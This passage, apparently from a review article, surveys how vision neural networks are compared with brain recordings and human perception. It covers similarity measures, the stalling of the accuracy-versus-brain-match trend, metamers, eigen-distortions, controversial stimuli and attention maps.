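3. They fit a mapping from that layer to the recordings, use it to predict the responses to the test images, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
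4. They divide the result by a ceiling, or plot it against one.

Choosing the layer on separate images matters because a network with 50 layers has 50 chances to fit the noise in one set of recordings.

The score from this procedure is called linear predictivity. If z(x) is the list of activations for image x, the predicted brain response is

ŷ(x) = W z(x) + b

where W holds one weight for each pairing of a unit with a neuron or voxel, and b is a constant for each neuron or voxel. Ridge regression chooses W and b to make this total as small as possible:

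Σ ‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + α‖W‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over the training images, where y(x) is the recorded response. The second part is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty, α, which keeps the weights small. When Gokce and colleagues compared layers, they reduced each one to 30,000 numbers, but one of their monkey data sets has only 3,200 images. With so many weights per neuron, regression without a penalty could fit every training response exactly, including the noise, and then predict responses to new images badly. Researchers choose α by testing several values on held-back parts of the training data.

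Dividing a model's score by the ceiling corrects for noise in the recordings. Suppose two sets of recordings from a neuron, each averaged over the same number of showings, correlate at 0.64. A model that captured the neuron's true response perfectly would correlate with either set at only √0.64, or 0.8. A raw score of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

### Which differences each measure ignores

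W can stretch, rotate and mix a model's activations, so without the penalty, two models whose activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation would get the same linear predictivity. With the penalty, rotating the activations still doesn't change the score, but stretching them can. The score also measures only how well the model predicts the brain recordings, not the reverse, so features that the brain lacks don't lower a model's score.

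Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance treat the two systems symmetrically. Let X and Y be tables of responses from a brain and a model, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron or unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version of CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images that are similar in one system are also similar in the other, much as in RSA.

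Procrustes distance is how far apart the two sets of points remain after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible:

d = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection. Researchers usually first scale X and Y to an overall size of 1 and, if one system has fewer units, add columns of zeros to its matrix. The distance is then 0 for a perfect match and about 1.41 for no match.

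In a simple example, a brain region has two neurons whose responses vary independently and by the same amount. One model has two units whose responses are the neurons' responses rotated by 45 degrees, so each unit's response is a mixture of both neurons' responses. In another model, each unit matches one neuron, except that one unit responds three times as strongly.

| Model | Linear predictivity without a penalty | CKA | Procrustes distance |
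|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The rotation does not affect any of the three measures. If one neuron responded to faces and the other to places, neither unit in the rotated model would be selective for faces or places, but the model would still score perfectly.

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) show in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* that the choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion. They compared networks with three streams of the human visual system: ventral, dorsal (which guides action) and lateral (which handles motion and social information). Networks trained on ImageNet closely resembled all three by linear predictivity and RSA. The team then used a measure that is sensitive to rotation of the response space. They broke down the responses of each brain region and network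 into twenty components, such as a response to faces or to food, and counted two images as similar if both activated the same component most strongly. By this measure, the networks resembled the ventral stream much more than the other two.

A low score can also mislead. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), two systems can represent the same features and still appear different because they pack them into neurons differently. In superposition, a system represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. If two systems each pack the same 1,000 independent features into 100 neurons at random, the paper's formula gives a CKA of about 0.09. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher if they pack them less tightly. Random packing is a worst case, since networks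 with similar designs may pack features in similar ways. But the team found signs of the effect in real vision networks, including CLIP. The networks appeared more similar to one another when the team compared features extracted from their activations instead of the activations themselves.

### Better object recognition stopped improving the match

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in monkey IT do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) explain in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this caused excitement because a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the ventral stream, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain by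 improving object recognition. Researchers could track this on Brain-Score, the public ranking, which scores any model submitted to it on unpublished data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. At first, models with higher ImageNet accuracy also predicted IT better.

Linsley and colleagues found that the trend later reversed on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a model has to match | Where the trend turned |
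|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score's IT data | Responses of monkey IT neurons to whole images | At about 70% accuracy on ImageNet |
| Maps of IT responses | How IT neurons respond as monkeys look at different parts of an image | At TResNet, a faster version of ResNet |
| ClickMe | Which parts of an image people mark as useful for recognising the object | At a ResNet-50 with adversarial training |

At the turning point on Brain-Score, the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. On the maps of IT responses, EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, did no better than a small 2019 network. Before the turning point, higher accuracy and larger training sets were associated with a better match to IT. Among the more accurate networks, none of the design choices the team examined explained which ones matched better.

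ClickMe suggests a reason for the reversal, although it involves no brain recordings. As networks became more accurate, they relied more on things that people did not mark, such as background textures and watermarks. When the team trained networks to rely on the marked parts, the networks predicted IT activity better.

The evidence that progress has stalled is stronger than the evidence for a reversal. The trend lines that Linsley and colleagues drew for Brain-Score follow only the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and Brain-Score's models differ in many ways at once. Gokce and colleagues varied training data, parameters and computation separately in a more controlled set of models. Scores rose with all three and then levelled off on all eight data sets. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. At small scales, the brain-inspired CORnet-S scored well and vision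 transformers scored poorly, but these differences shrank as training increased.

Gokce and colleagues summarised the results with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

S is the score and X is the amount of data, parameters or computation. The constants E, A, λ and α come from fitting the curve, and this α is unrelated to the penalty in ridge regression. As X grows, S approaches the limit E. A rising curve of this form can level off but never turn down, so a good fit doesn't by itself rule out a fall in the score. The team also left some larger models out of the fitting, and these stayed close to the curve, which is better evidence against a fall. The studies also plot different things, since a network can become more accurate without becoming larger.

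Two other changes kept raising scores. Training the model partly on brain recordings helped for most data sets and improved predictions on other data sets too. Using more recordings to fit W had the largest effect, and each doubling added a roughly constant amount to the score. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many images the experimenters showed.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Scores could also level off because models have become as similar to brains as brains are to one another. Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, which checks for this. The experimenter chooses a measure of similarity and uses it to compare every pair of animals or people, and then to compare the model with each of them. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the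 brains than the brains are from one another. A model of a whole organism must also pass a similar test of behaviour, so a network that recognises objects better than people do would fail.

By this standard, models have little room to improve on some benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal score on a widely used set of macaque IT recordings that Najib Majaj and colleagues published in 2015. The figure is nearly as high in mouse visual cortex, but models remain far below the animal-to-animal score in part of monkey frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues argue that researchers should replace the nearly saturated benchmarks with harder ones.

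A model can pass this test with one measure and fail it with another, so a pass means little unless the researchers justify their choice of measure. And with few animals, the statistical test may show no difference because there is too little data. Two monkeys give only two animal-to-animal scores, one for predicting each from the other. A standard rank test of two scores against two can't reach significance at the 5% level, however different the scores are.

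### Choosing the mapping by comparing animals

Comparisons between brains can also help researchers choose a mapping. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should match a brain under the same kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. Matching neurons one to one would be too strict if real animals' brains didn't match each other that way, and a mapping that could turn almost any responses into any others would be too loose.

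No one can search every possible set of functions, so the team compared several familiar kinds of mapping. A good one should show that the same brain area is similar across animals and that different areas are not. They combined these requirements in a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between one animal's responses in an area and the same area in other animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. The numbers in this table are invented to show why a mapping can be too strict or too flexible:

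| Mapping | a: same area | b: other areas | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Suitable | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Too flexible | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The team first tried this on copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. A linear mapping between copies worked only moderately well. The units' weighted sums were almost linearly related across copies, but each unit then applies a non-linear function, which disrupted this relationship. A mapping that undid this function, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the function was more accurate and distinguished the layers better. Of the other mappings tried, matching individual units was too strict and using a seven-layer network was too flexible.

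In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the same mapping again predicted responses best. In human fMRI data, ridge regression predicted responses best, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the non-linear step is no longer detectable.

Two animals' brain responses can be predicted from each other, so Thobani and colleagues map from brain to model as well as from model to brain. Topographic networks are trained in a way that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in visual cortex. Predicting the models from the brain clearly favoured these networks over others, while predicting the brain from the models hardly separated the two groups. Only the brain-to-model direction penalises a model for features that the brain lacks. But a recording covers only some of the brain's neurons, so features that seem to be missing may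 be present in unrecorded neurons.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that a mapping can predict accurately and still tell mechanisms apart. The silhouette score measures how well a mapping separates brain areas or layers, which is probably easier than separating rival models of one area. Their conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Avitan and Golan's model-recovery tests, where flexible fitting made networks hard to tell apart. Mapping in both directions also spread the models' scores further apart, but a wider spread doesn't show that the highest-scoring model is the right one.

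### Many models tie for first place

Höfling and colleagues tested how well ordinary scores distinguish between models. In their fMRI experiment, ten people watched 1,000 three-second clips three times each and another 102 clips ten times each. The team compared the recordings with 47 models, 26 of which were ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks with the same indoor scenes. The others included ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised networks, several versions of CLIP, video networks and VGGT, which reconstructs scenes in three dimensions.

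For each model and each of 19 brain regions, the team used the 1,000 clips to choose the best of up to 15 layers, then scored that layer on the other 102 clips by linear predictivity and RSA. Meta's V-JEPA 2 video networks had the highest overall scores on both measures. Two versions of CLIP and VGGT were also among the best, although they differ from V-JEPA 2 in design, training data and objective.

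The team resampled the ten people to get a 95% confidence interval for the top model's average score, and counted any model whose average fell inside that interval as effectively tied with the top model. Most regions had several such models. Some of the ties may reflect the small number of people, since a sample of ten gives a wide interval. The team scored every model on the same ten people, so comparing models within each person would probably have separated some of the tied ones.

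The earlier result that the best models reached or passed the pairwise ceiling came from linear predictivity, and it held in almost every region. RSA gave different results for the same models and scans. One V-JEPA 2 network reached 86% of the pairwise score in V6, a region of the dorsal stream, but only 57% in V1 and 30% in a region that responds to faces. A model can also match another person's score and still leave much of the response unexplained. By linear predictivity, another V-JEPA 2 network explained 40% of the variance in MST, a motion area, and 16% in V1, though some of the remaining variance is noise.

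### The pattern of relations between regions

Höfling and colleagues then developed alignment pattern analysis, which adds a second requirement. In one person, they take the responses of a region such as V1 and measure how well they match every visual region in another person. The resulting list of scores is V1's alignment pattern. A model layer that resembles V1 should produce a similar list, so the team correlates the two. In this invented example, two models tie on V1:

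| | V1 | V2 | V4 | MST | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.35 |

Model A matches each region less well than another person's V1 does, but its scores decline across regions in the same pattern. Model B matches every region about equally well, so it does not resemble V1 in particular.

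The real patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between regions, which the team derived from brain scans of 1,065 other people. This makes it less likely that the patterns are an accident of the video experiment.

No model matched the patterns as closely as people's patterns matched one another, and models that tied on the ordinary score often had very different pattern scores. Requiring a model to be among the best on both scores removed most of the candidates for most regions, including nearly all the V-JEPA networks, which had low pattern scores in most regions.

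The main version of this analysis uses representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test one layer at a time. A network that fails could still have layers whose order broadly follows the visual hierarchy. But the failure is a reason not to conclude that a particular layer works like V1 just because it predicts V1 well.

### Comparing only what bears on a choice

An image's brightness or an object's position may strongly affect a brain's responses without helping to tell a car from a plane. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) remove such information before comparing systems. For each pair of categories, they find the direction in one monkey's neural responses that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures, for example, how strongly the responses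 indicate a plane rather than a car. They do the same for the other monkey or for a model, then correlate the two sets of decision variables image by image. They calculate the correlation within each category, so two systems don't score highly just because both can tell cars from planes.

Noise lowers these correlations too. To correct for it, the team splits each system's neurons or units into two halves and calculates a decision variable from each half. The team then divides the average correlation between systems by the average correlation between halves of the same system. Averages of 0.30 and 0.60, for example, would give a corrected value of 0.50.

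The comparison used the 2015 recordings by Majaj and colleagues, in which two macaques viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. Each model's activations came from its penultimate layer.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 standard ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger data sets | 0.24 |

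On these recordings, Feather and colleagues found that the best models reached about 90% of the animal-to-animal level by linear predictivity. The average standard network here reached only about half that level. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with the best models, but the choice of measure clearly affects the score too.

Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to correlate less with the monkey recordings (r = −0.70). This independently supports a reversal, with some reservations. The recordings covered only two monkeys, with about 100 neurons each, and the monkeys viewed the images without having to make any choices. The result may also depend on using the penultimate layer of every network. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, found that convolutional networks predicted human EEG well from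 their early layers but much less well from their deepest ones. A more accurate network might therefore have a less brain-like penultimate layer even if its best layer is as brain-like as that of a less accurate network.

Qian and colleagues also re-examined the early finding that networks share far more errors with one another than people do. They attribute much of this to the readout, which averaged the probabilities of related ImageNet labels and so led different networks to favour the same few answers. With a readout fitted to the task instead, error consistency between networks fell and was more in line with their decision variable correlations.

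Smaller choices in the analysis can also change results. Baghel and colleagues found that vision transformers predicted EEG better when the analysis kept the activations for each image patch separate instead of pooling them. Höfling and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the ranking of models changed with the measure of similarity. A claim that one model is more brain-like than another is therefore incomplete without the measure, the layer and the method of extracting activations.

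### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

Despite these criticisms, Chen and Bonner (2025) provide strong evidence in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that some of the similarity between networks and brains is not a product of the method. They broke down the layers of many networks into more than 200,000 dimensions and gave each dimension two scores. Universality is how well the activations of other networks predict the dimension, taking the median over those networks. Brain similarity is how well fMRI responses predict it, averaged over eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs. This mapping runs from brain to model, so a dimension that the brain lacks gets a low brain similarity score.

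Most dimensions scored near zero on both. The small number that nearly every network shared were also the ones that the brain predicted best. This held for three groups of networks:

| What differed between the networks | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After allowing for each dimension's rank by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 0.65 | 0.40 |
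| Training task | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The last column shows that the relationship does not arise simply because the dimensions with the most variance are easiest to predict. Chen and Bonner got similar results when they matched dimensions one to one instead of using regression, so the flexibility of regression does not explain the relationship either. Untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another, but these were much less like the brain's, which suggests that training contributes to the similarity.

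Very few dimensions were both brain-like and specific to certain model designs or tasks. In the later layers, the most universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sports. Mahner, Lam and colleagues similarly found that the dimensions most widely shared among models are the closest to human similarity judgements.

The result also helps explain why so many models get similar scores. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, the RSA scores with the brain hardly fell, and their average rose slightly. If a score depends mainly on a few dimensions that nearly all networks learn, it is a poor measure of the thousands of others. The critics are right that the usual scores separate models poorly, but the shared dimensions show that the scores still detect a real resemblance to the brain.

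Chen and Bonner point out that universality depends on which networks they compare. They used mostly conventional networks trained on natural photographs, and the test images were also photographs. Other network designs, or images such as drawings, might give different results. They also don't claim that all networks are equally brain-like, since scores still varied within each group.

### What noise, few subjects and the choice of images do to scores

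The small number of shared dimensions may partly reflect the limits of fMRI. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* split repeated scans from the same large data set into halves to find which dimensions of the brain's response were reproducible. In visual areas from V1 to V4, three dimensions accounted for 89% of the reproducible response, on average. Responses from another person recovered the first of these almost completely (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the first ten slightly less well (0.87). A voxel averages over neighbouring neurons, so a feature that varies between them could be important to the brain and still be lost in the scans. Chen and Bonner's pattern remained after a correction for how reliable the scans are between people, but such a correction cannot restore detail that the scanner did not record.

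Noise also makes different kinds of recording hard to compare. In the study by Gokce and colleagues, scores for EEG and MEG levelled off lower than those for fMRI and electrodes, even after correction for noise. But the eight data sets also differ in their images and in the number available for fitting, from 135 to 70,000, so the lower scores don't show that models are worse at matching the rapid responses that EEG and MEG measure.

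Both the scores and the ceilings are uncertain when there are few subjects. The widely used IT recordings by Majaj and colleagues come from two monkeys. If these two were unusually alike, the animal-to-animal score would be too high and models would appear worse than they are, whereas if they were unusually different, models would appear to reach the ceiling too soon. Showing each monkey more images would improve the fit of W but would not tell us how much monkeys vary.

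The choice of images matters too. Bowers and colleagues object to relying on overall prediction scores because many properties vary together in ordinary photographs. The images in the IT recordings partly avoid this problem by placing objects on unrelated backgrounds, but critics argued that networks predict IT disproportionately well because of how they process these backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT itself represents more than an object's category, so experimenters should first check how well one monkey's IT predicts another's response to the background. Settling the question for a particular model would require images in which the object and background change independently, and a separate score for each.

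## Computation: testing what a model uses and ignores

A claim that a model performs the same operation as human vision can mean that the two compute the same function, giving the same output for every possible image. It can also mean that they reach that output through the same sequence of transformations, or that their parts correspond, so that a particular group of units plays the same role as a particular group of neurons.

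Quicksort and bubblesort, for example, compute the same function by different sequences of steps. Two machines could also follow the same sequence with different circuits. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* makes a related distinction between functional models, which are meant to capture how a system behaves, and mechanistic models, which are meant to recreate how it works internally.

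Evidence about sequences and parts usually comes from timing a system or interfering with it. To test whether two systems compute the same function, researchers can use images alone to find which changes each system ignores. For example, a four-pixel image with brightness values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one with values 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a program that reports the average gives 5 for both. A program that reports the largest value gives 5 for the first image and 8 for the second. This comparison proves that the programs compute different functions, however often they agree on other images.

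Shared invariances prove less, because two systems can ignore the same changes and still produce different outputs. For example, a program that reports the sum of the four values ignores exactly the same changes as one that reports their average.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Metamers are physically different images that one system treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, and colour matches of this kind helped scientists to discover that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for neural networks and showed them to people:

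1. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activations of one layer.
2. They ran an image of random noise through the same network and measured how far its activations in that layer were from the photograph's.
3. They adjusted the pixels of the noise image to reduce this distance, without changing the network's weights, and repeated the step until the activations nearly matched.
4. They asked people to assign the resulting image to one of sixteen categories.

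The team counted a match as successful only if it was far closer than the match between two random photographs and the network gave the new image the same label as the original. When a network processes an image in a single pass, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer. If people shared the network's invariances, they would put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. The team did not expect the two images to look identical, because people notice many differences that are irrelevant to naming an object.

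People could recognise metamers from the early layers of ten networks, but their accuracy fell for metamers from later layers, to near the guessing rate of 6%. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise to people, although the networks recognised them as well as they did the photographs. Self-supervised networks gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely more on shape than on texture, so texture bias was not the explanation.

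Adversarial training made late-layer metamers much easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. The benefit did not seem to come from robustness itself. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted misleading alterations equally well, but the one that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first stage imitated V1.

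Brain-Score results largely did not reflect these differences. Across 26 networks, the recognisability of a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network predicted brain responses in V1, V2, V4 or IT. Brain-Score tests predictions on a fixed set of images, so it does not include the images that a particular network confuses.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise a network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network and unnecessary for recognising objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since images that matched a photograph in several networks at once were easier to recognise. However, groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked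 natural but were hard to recognise. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) similarly tests whether images that match for some models fitted to human brain responses also match for others.

Passing the metamer test is weak evidence that a model is similar to human vision. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because the only image to match a photograph would be the photograph itself. Failing is stronger evidence of a difference, but how much the difference matters depends on which images the model is meant to explain. A network might ignore the same changes as people across all ordinary photographs and differ from them only on images that look like noise. It would not compute the same function as human vision, but it could still be a good model of how people see photographs.

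### Measuring what people ignore

Researchers cannot generate human metamers in this way because they cannot calculate how each pixel affects the activity of a whole brain. In *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) instead started with a photograph and measured how much they could change it before a person noticed.

A network still supplied the directions in which the photograph could change. The team used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because Feather and colleagues had found its metamers relatively easy to recognise. For an early, a middle and a late layer, they calculated how strongly each pair of features responded together:

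G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

F_ik is the response of feature i at position k in the image. Summing over positions discards information about where things are, so G describes something like texture. The team found the main directions in which G varied across 1,000 photographs and chose three for each layer. They could then alter any photograph along one of these directions by a chosen amount.

Eight people took part. In each trial, a person looked at a fixed point while three images appeared in turn to one side of it, for 200 milliseconds each. The first two were the original and the altered photograph, in random order, and the person had to say which one the third image matched. The computer made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure settles at the size of change for which a person answers correctly about 71% of the time. Each person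 completed 1,350 trials, with new images generated during the experiment.

The table gives the average thresholds at two distances from the point of gaze. One unit is the standard deviation of that kind of change across the 1,000 photographs.

| Layer that defined the change | Threshold at 4 degrees | Threshold at 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.19 |

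These units are not fully comparable between layers, because the chosen directions accounted for different shares of the variation in each layer. The team therefore also measured how much the altered photographs differed from the originals at the threshold. On all four measures, including a simple one based on contrast, changes defined by the early layer had to be the largest for people to notice them. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early features match human sensitivity less well than its late features do.

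This is compatible with the finding that early-layer metamers are easy to recognise and late-layer ones are not, because the earlier experiment tested whether people notice differences that the network ignores, while MAME tests whether the network registers differences that people miss. An early layer that keeps almost everything in the image can easily pass the first test but fail the second, because it registers details that people can't see. A late layer can respond to changes that people notice easily and still discard much of the other information they need to recognise the image.

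The result comes from one network, three directions per layer, and images that people saw in their peripheral vision. Kamao and colleagues suggest that early vision may depend more on the particular image. If so, directions calculated across many photographs would describe early vision poorly.

### The most and least visible changes

An older method finds separate directions for each image and tests both kinds of failure. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) calculated the small changes to a photograph that a model predicts will be most and least visible, then measured how easily people could see each one.

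Let J be a table of how much each unit's activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. If the units are equally noisy, the model's sensitivity to a small change u is the length of Ju. The changes with the highest and lowest sensitivity are eigenvectors of the matrix JᵀJ, which gives eigen-distortions their name. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, and the model predicts that

threshold = β / √λ

where β depends on the amount of noise. If λ is 400 for the most visible change and 4 for the least visible, people should need to make the second change ten times as strong before they can see it.

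The experimenters showed people an original and a distorted photograph and asked which looked more distorted. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between people's thresholds for seeing the two changes. It is 0 if people see both changes equally easily and 2.3 if one threshold is ten times the other. A higher score is better because it means the model's two changes differ more in how visible they are to people.

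The early layers of VGG-16 scored better than its deeper layers, and the details fit both of the later experiments. In deeper layers, the change that the network predicted to be most visible became easier for people to see, as MAME would suggest. But the change that it predicted to be least visible generally became easier to see too, which means the deeper layers were insensitive to changes that people notice.

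Berardino and colleagues then compared models that they had fitted to people's ratings of distorted images. A general-purpose convolutional network with 436,908 adjustable parameters correlated with ratings of new images at 0.86. A model with only 12 parameters, designed to imitate the relay between the eye and the cortex, did nearly as well, at 0.82, and its eigen-distortions agreed with human sensitivity much better than the large network's did. Even the eigen-distortions of a simplified version, which correlated with the ratings at only 0.74, agreed better than the large network's. Both small models divide each response by a local average of brightness or contrast, which seemed to explain their advantage.

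Eigen-distortions can't separate two models that predict the same most and least visible image changes but differ on the changes in between. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) address this in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* by choosing the pair of changes for which a set of models differs most. They note that models can represent the similarities among widely different photographs in the same way, and so score alike on representational measures, yet respond differently to small changes in any one photograph.

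### Images on which two models disagree

Avitan and Golan's suggestion of choosing images that divide the models has a precedent in controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently. Whatever a person answers, at least one model must be wrong about that person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated such images by starting with noise and adjusting the pixels to increase this score:

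c = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

In this example, the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, and p is the probability that a model assigns to each digit. Suppose A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.02 for a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.90. An image therefore scores highly only if both models are confident and disagree. The team used images that scored at least 0.75.

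Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit appeared in 720 of these images and in 100 real handwritten digits. The images designed to make two ordinary discriminative networks disagree usually looked meaningless to people, so neither network predicted the human answers. When one of the two models was generative, people usually saw the digit that the generative model had identified. Of the nine models, the one that best predicted the human answers overall was a generative model that learned separately what each digit looks like. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small pictures of objects, the best of seven models was a joint energy model (the partly generative kind that Chang Ortega and colleagues later studied).

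None of the models reached the human ceiling in either experiment. On the natural images alone, some discriminative networks predicted people's answers better than the winning models did. On the controversial images alone, the joint energy model did no better than networks with adversarial training. Golan and colleagues treat the results as a sign that human recognition may include some generative inference. The results are stronger evidence that ordinary classifiers make the wrong assumptions about unfamiliar images than that people classify images the way either winning model does.

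Images chosen to make models disagree are also useful for comparing models with people's real judgements of faces, as they were with simulated judgements. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks of the same design, trained on different tasks, with people's judgements of how different two faces looked. Pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree clearly identified which network best matched people's judgements, while random pairs and pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences did not. The best match was a network trained to work out the settings used to generate each face by computer.

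One objection to optimising pixels from noise is that it exploits each model's peculiarities and produces images too strange for a fair test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) partly answers this by using an image generator, so that all 1,008 images contained object-like forms. The study tested four networks that resist adversarial alterations, and each image made two of them confidently choose different categories. None of the four agreed with people at a rate significantly different from chance. Adversarial training may therefore make metamers more recognisable without giving a network human-like boundaries between categories. The experimenters chose these images to make networks disagree, so the result is weak evidence of how often the networks would differ from people on ordinary photographs.

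### Mapping the regions that matter

A more direct approach is to ask which parts of an image people and models rely on. For *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took their maps of the parts people rely on from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, a player picks out the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and a neural network in ClickMe. A pixel's importance in the maps is the probability that players select it.

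ClickMe has maps for 196,499 photographs, compared with 200 for Clicktionary, but ClickMe's maps are less reliable. Players also have a reason to choose parts that help the network, which may differ from those that help people. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the ClickMe maps mostly cover the object and favour its front or face.

Fel and colleagues mapped how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They calculated the rank correlation between this map and the human map, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best of 84 networks reached only 38% of this human level. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, reached 22%, an early sign of the reversal on ClickMe that Linsley and colleagues later described.

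Even these figures may overstate how closely the networks match people. Players tend to select the middle of a photograph, and Fel and colleagues found that only half of the networks did better than a single average map applied to every image.

The team then trained four networks to match the human maps as well as to classify photographs. Their method, the neural harmonizer, compares each network's map with the human one at several levels of detail and penalises differences in the most important regions. A vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. A network can therefore use the regions that people find useful and still be accurate. But the training optimised the same kind of map that the test measured, so the higher score alone does not show that the network learned to recognise objects as people do.

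### Gaze and attention in captioning models

The attention weights of a model that describes pictures in words form another kind of map. They set how much the model draws on each part of the image as it writes each word. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared these weights with the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some people described the scene, and others described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to.

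The team trained four models on the same captions. Each combined an encoder, which processes the image, with a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder was either an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, or a transformer, which can draw directly on every earlier word.

| | Match with where people looked, as a share of human agreement | Patches effectively attended to, out of 196 | Correlation between maps for the two tasks |
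|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89% | About 195 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 81–83% | About 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional + transformer | 60–74% | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer + transformer | 47–57% | 121–148 | 0.35 |

The models with LSTM decoders matched human gaze best by rank correlation, even though they spread their attention almost evenly over the whole picture. Rank correlation depends only on how the patches are ordered by weight, so weights of 0.0052, 0.0051 and 0.0050 give the same result as 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The transformer decoders concentrated their attention more, as people do, but on less human-like places. When the task changed, the transformers' attention shifted more than people's gaze did, and the LSTMs' attention shifted less.

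The human level is low, since the maps of two people correlated at only about 0.25. On the scene-description task, a 2006 program that marks whatever stands out in a picture matched people about as well as the best captioning model did. Christian and colleagues warn that the decoders differed in size and depth, so decoder type may not explain the whole difference.

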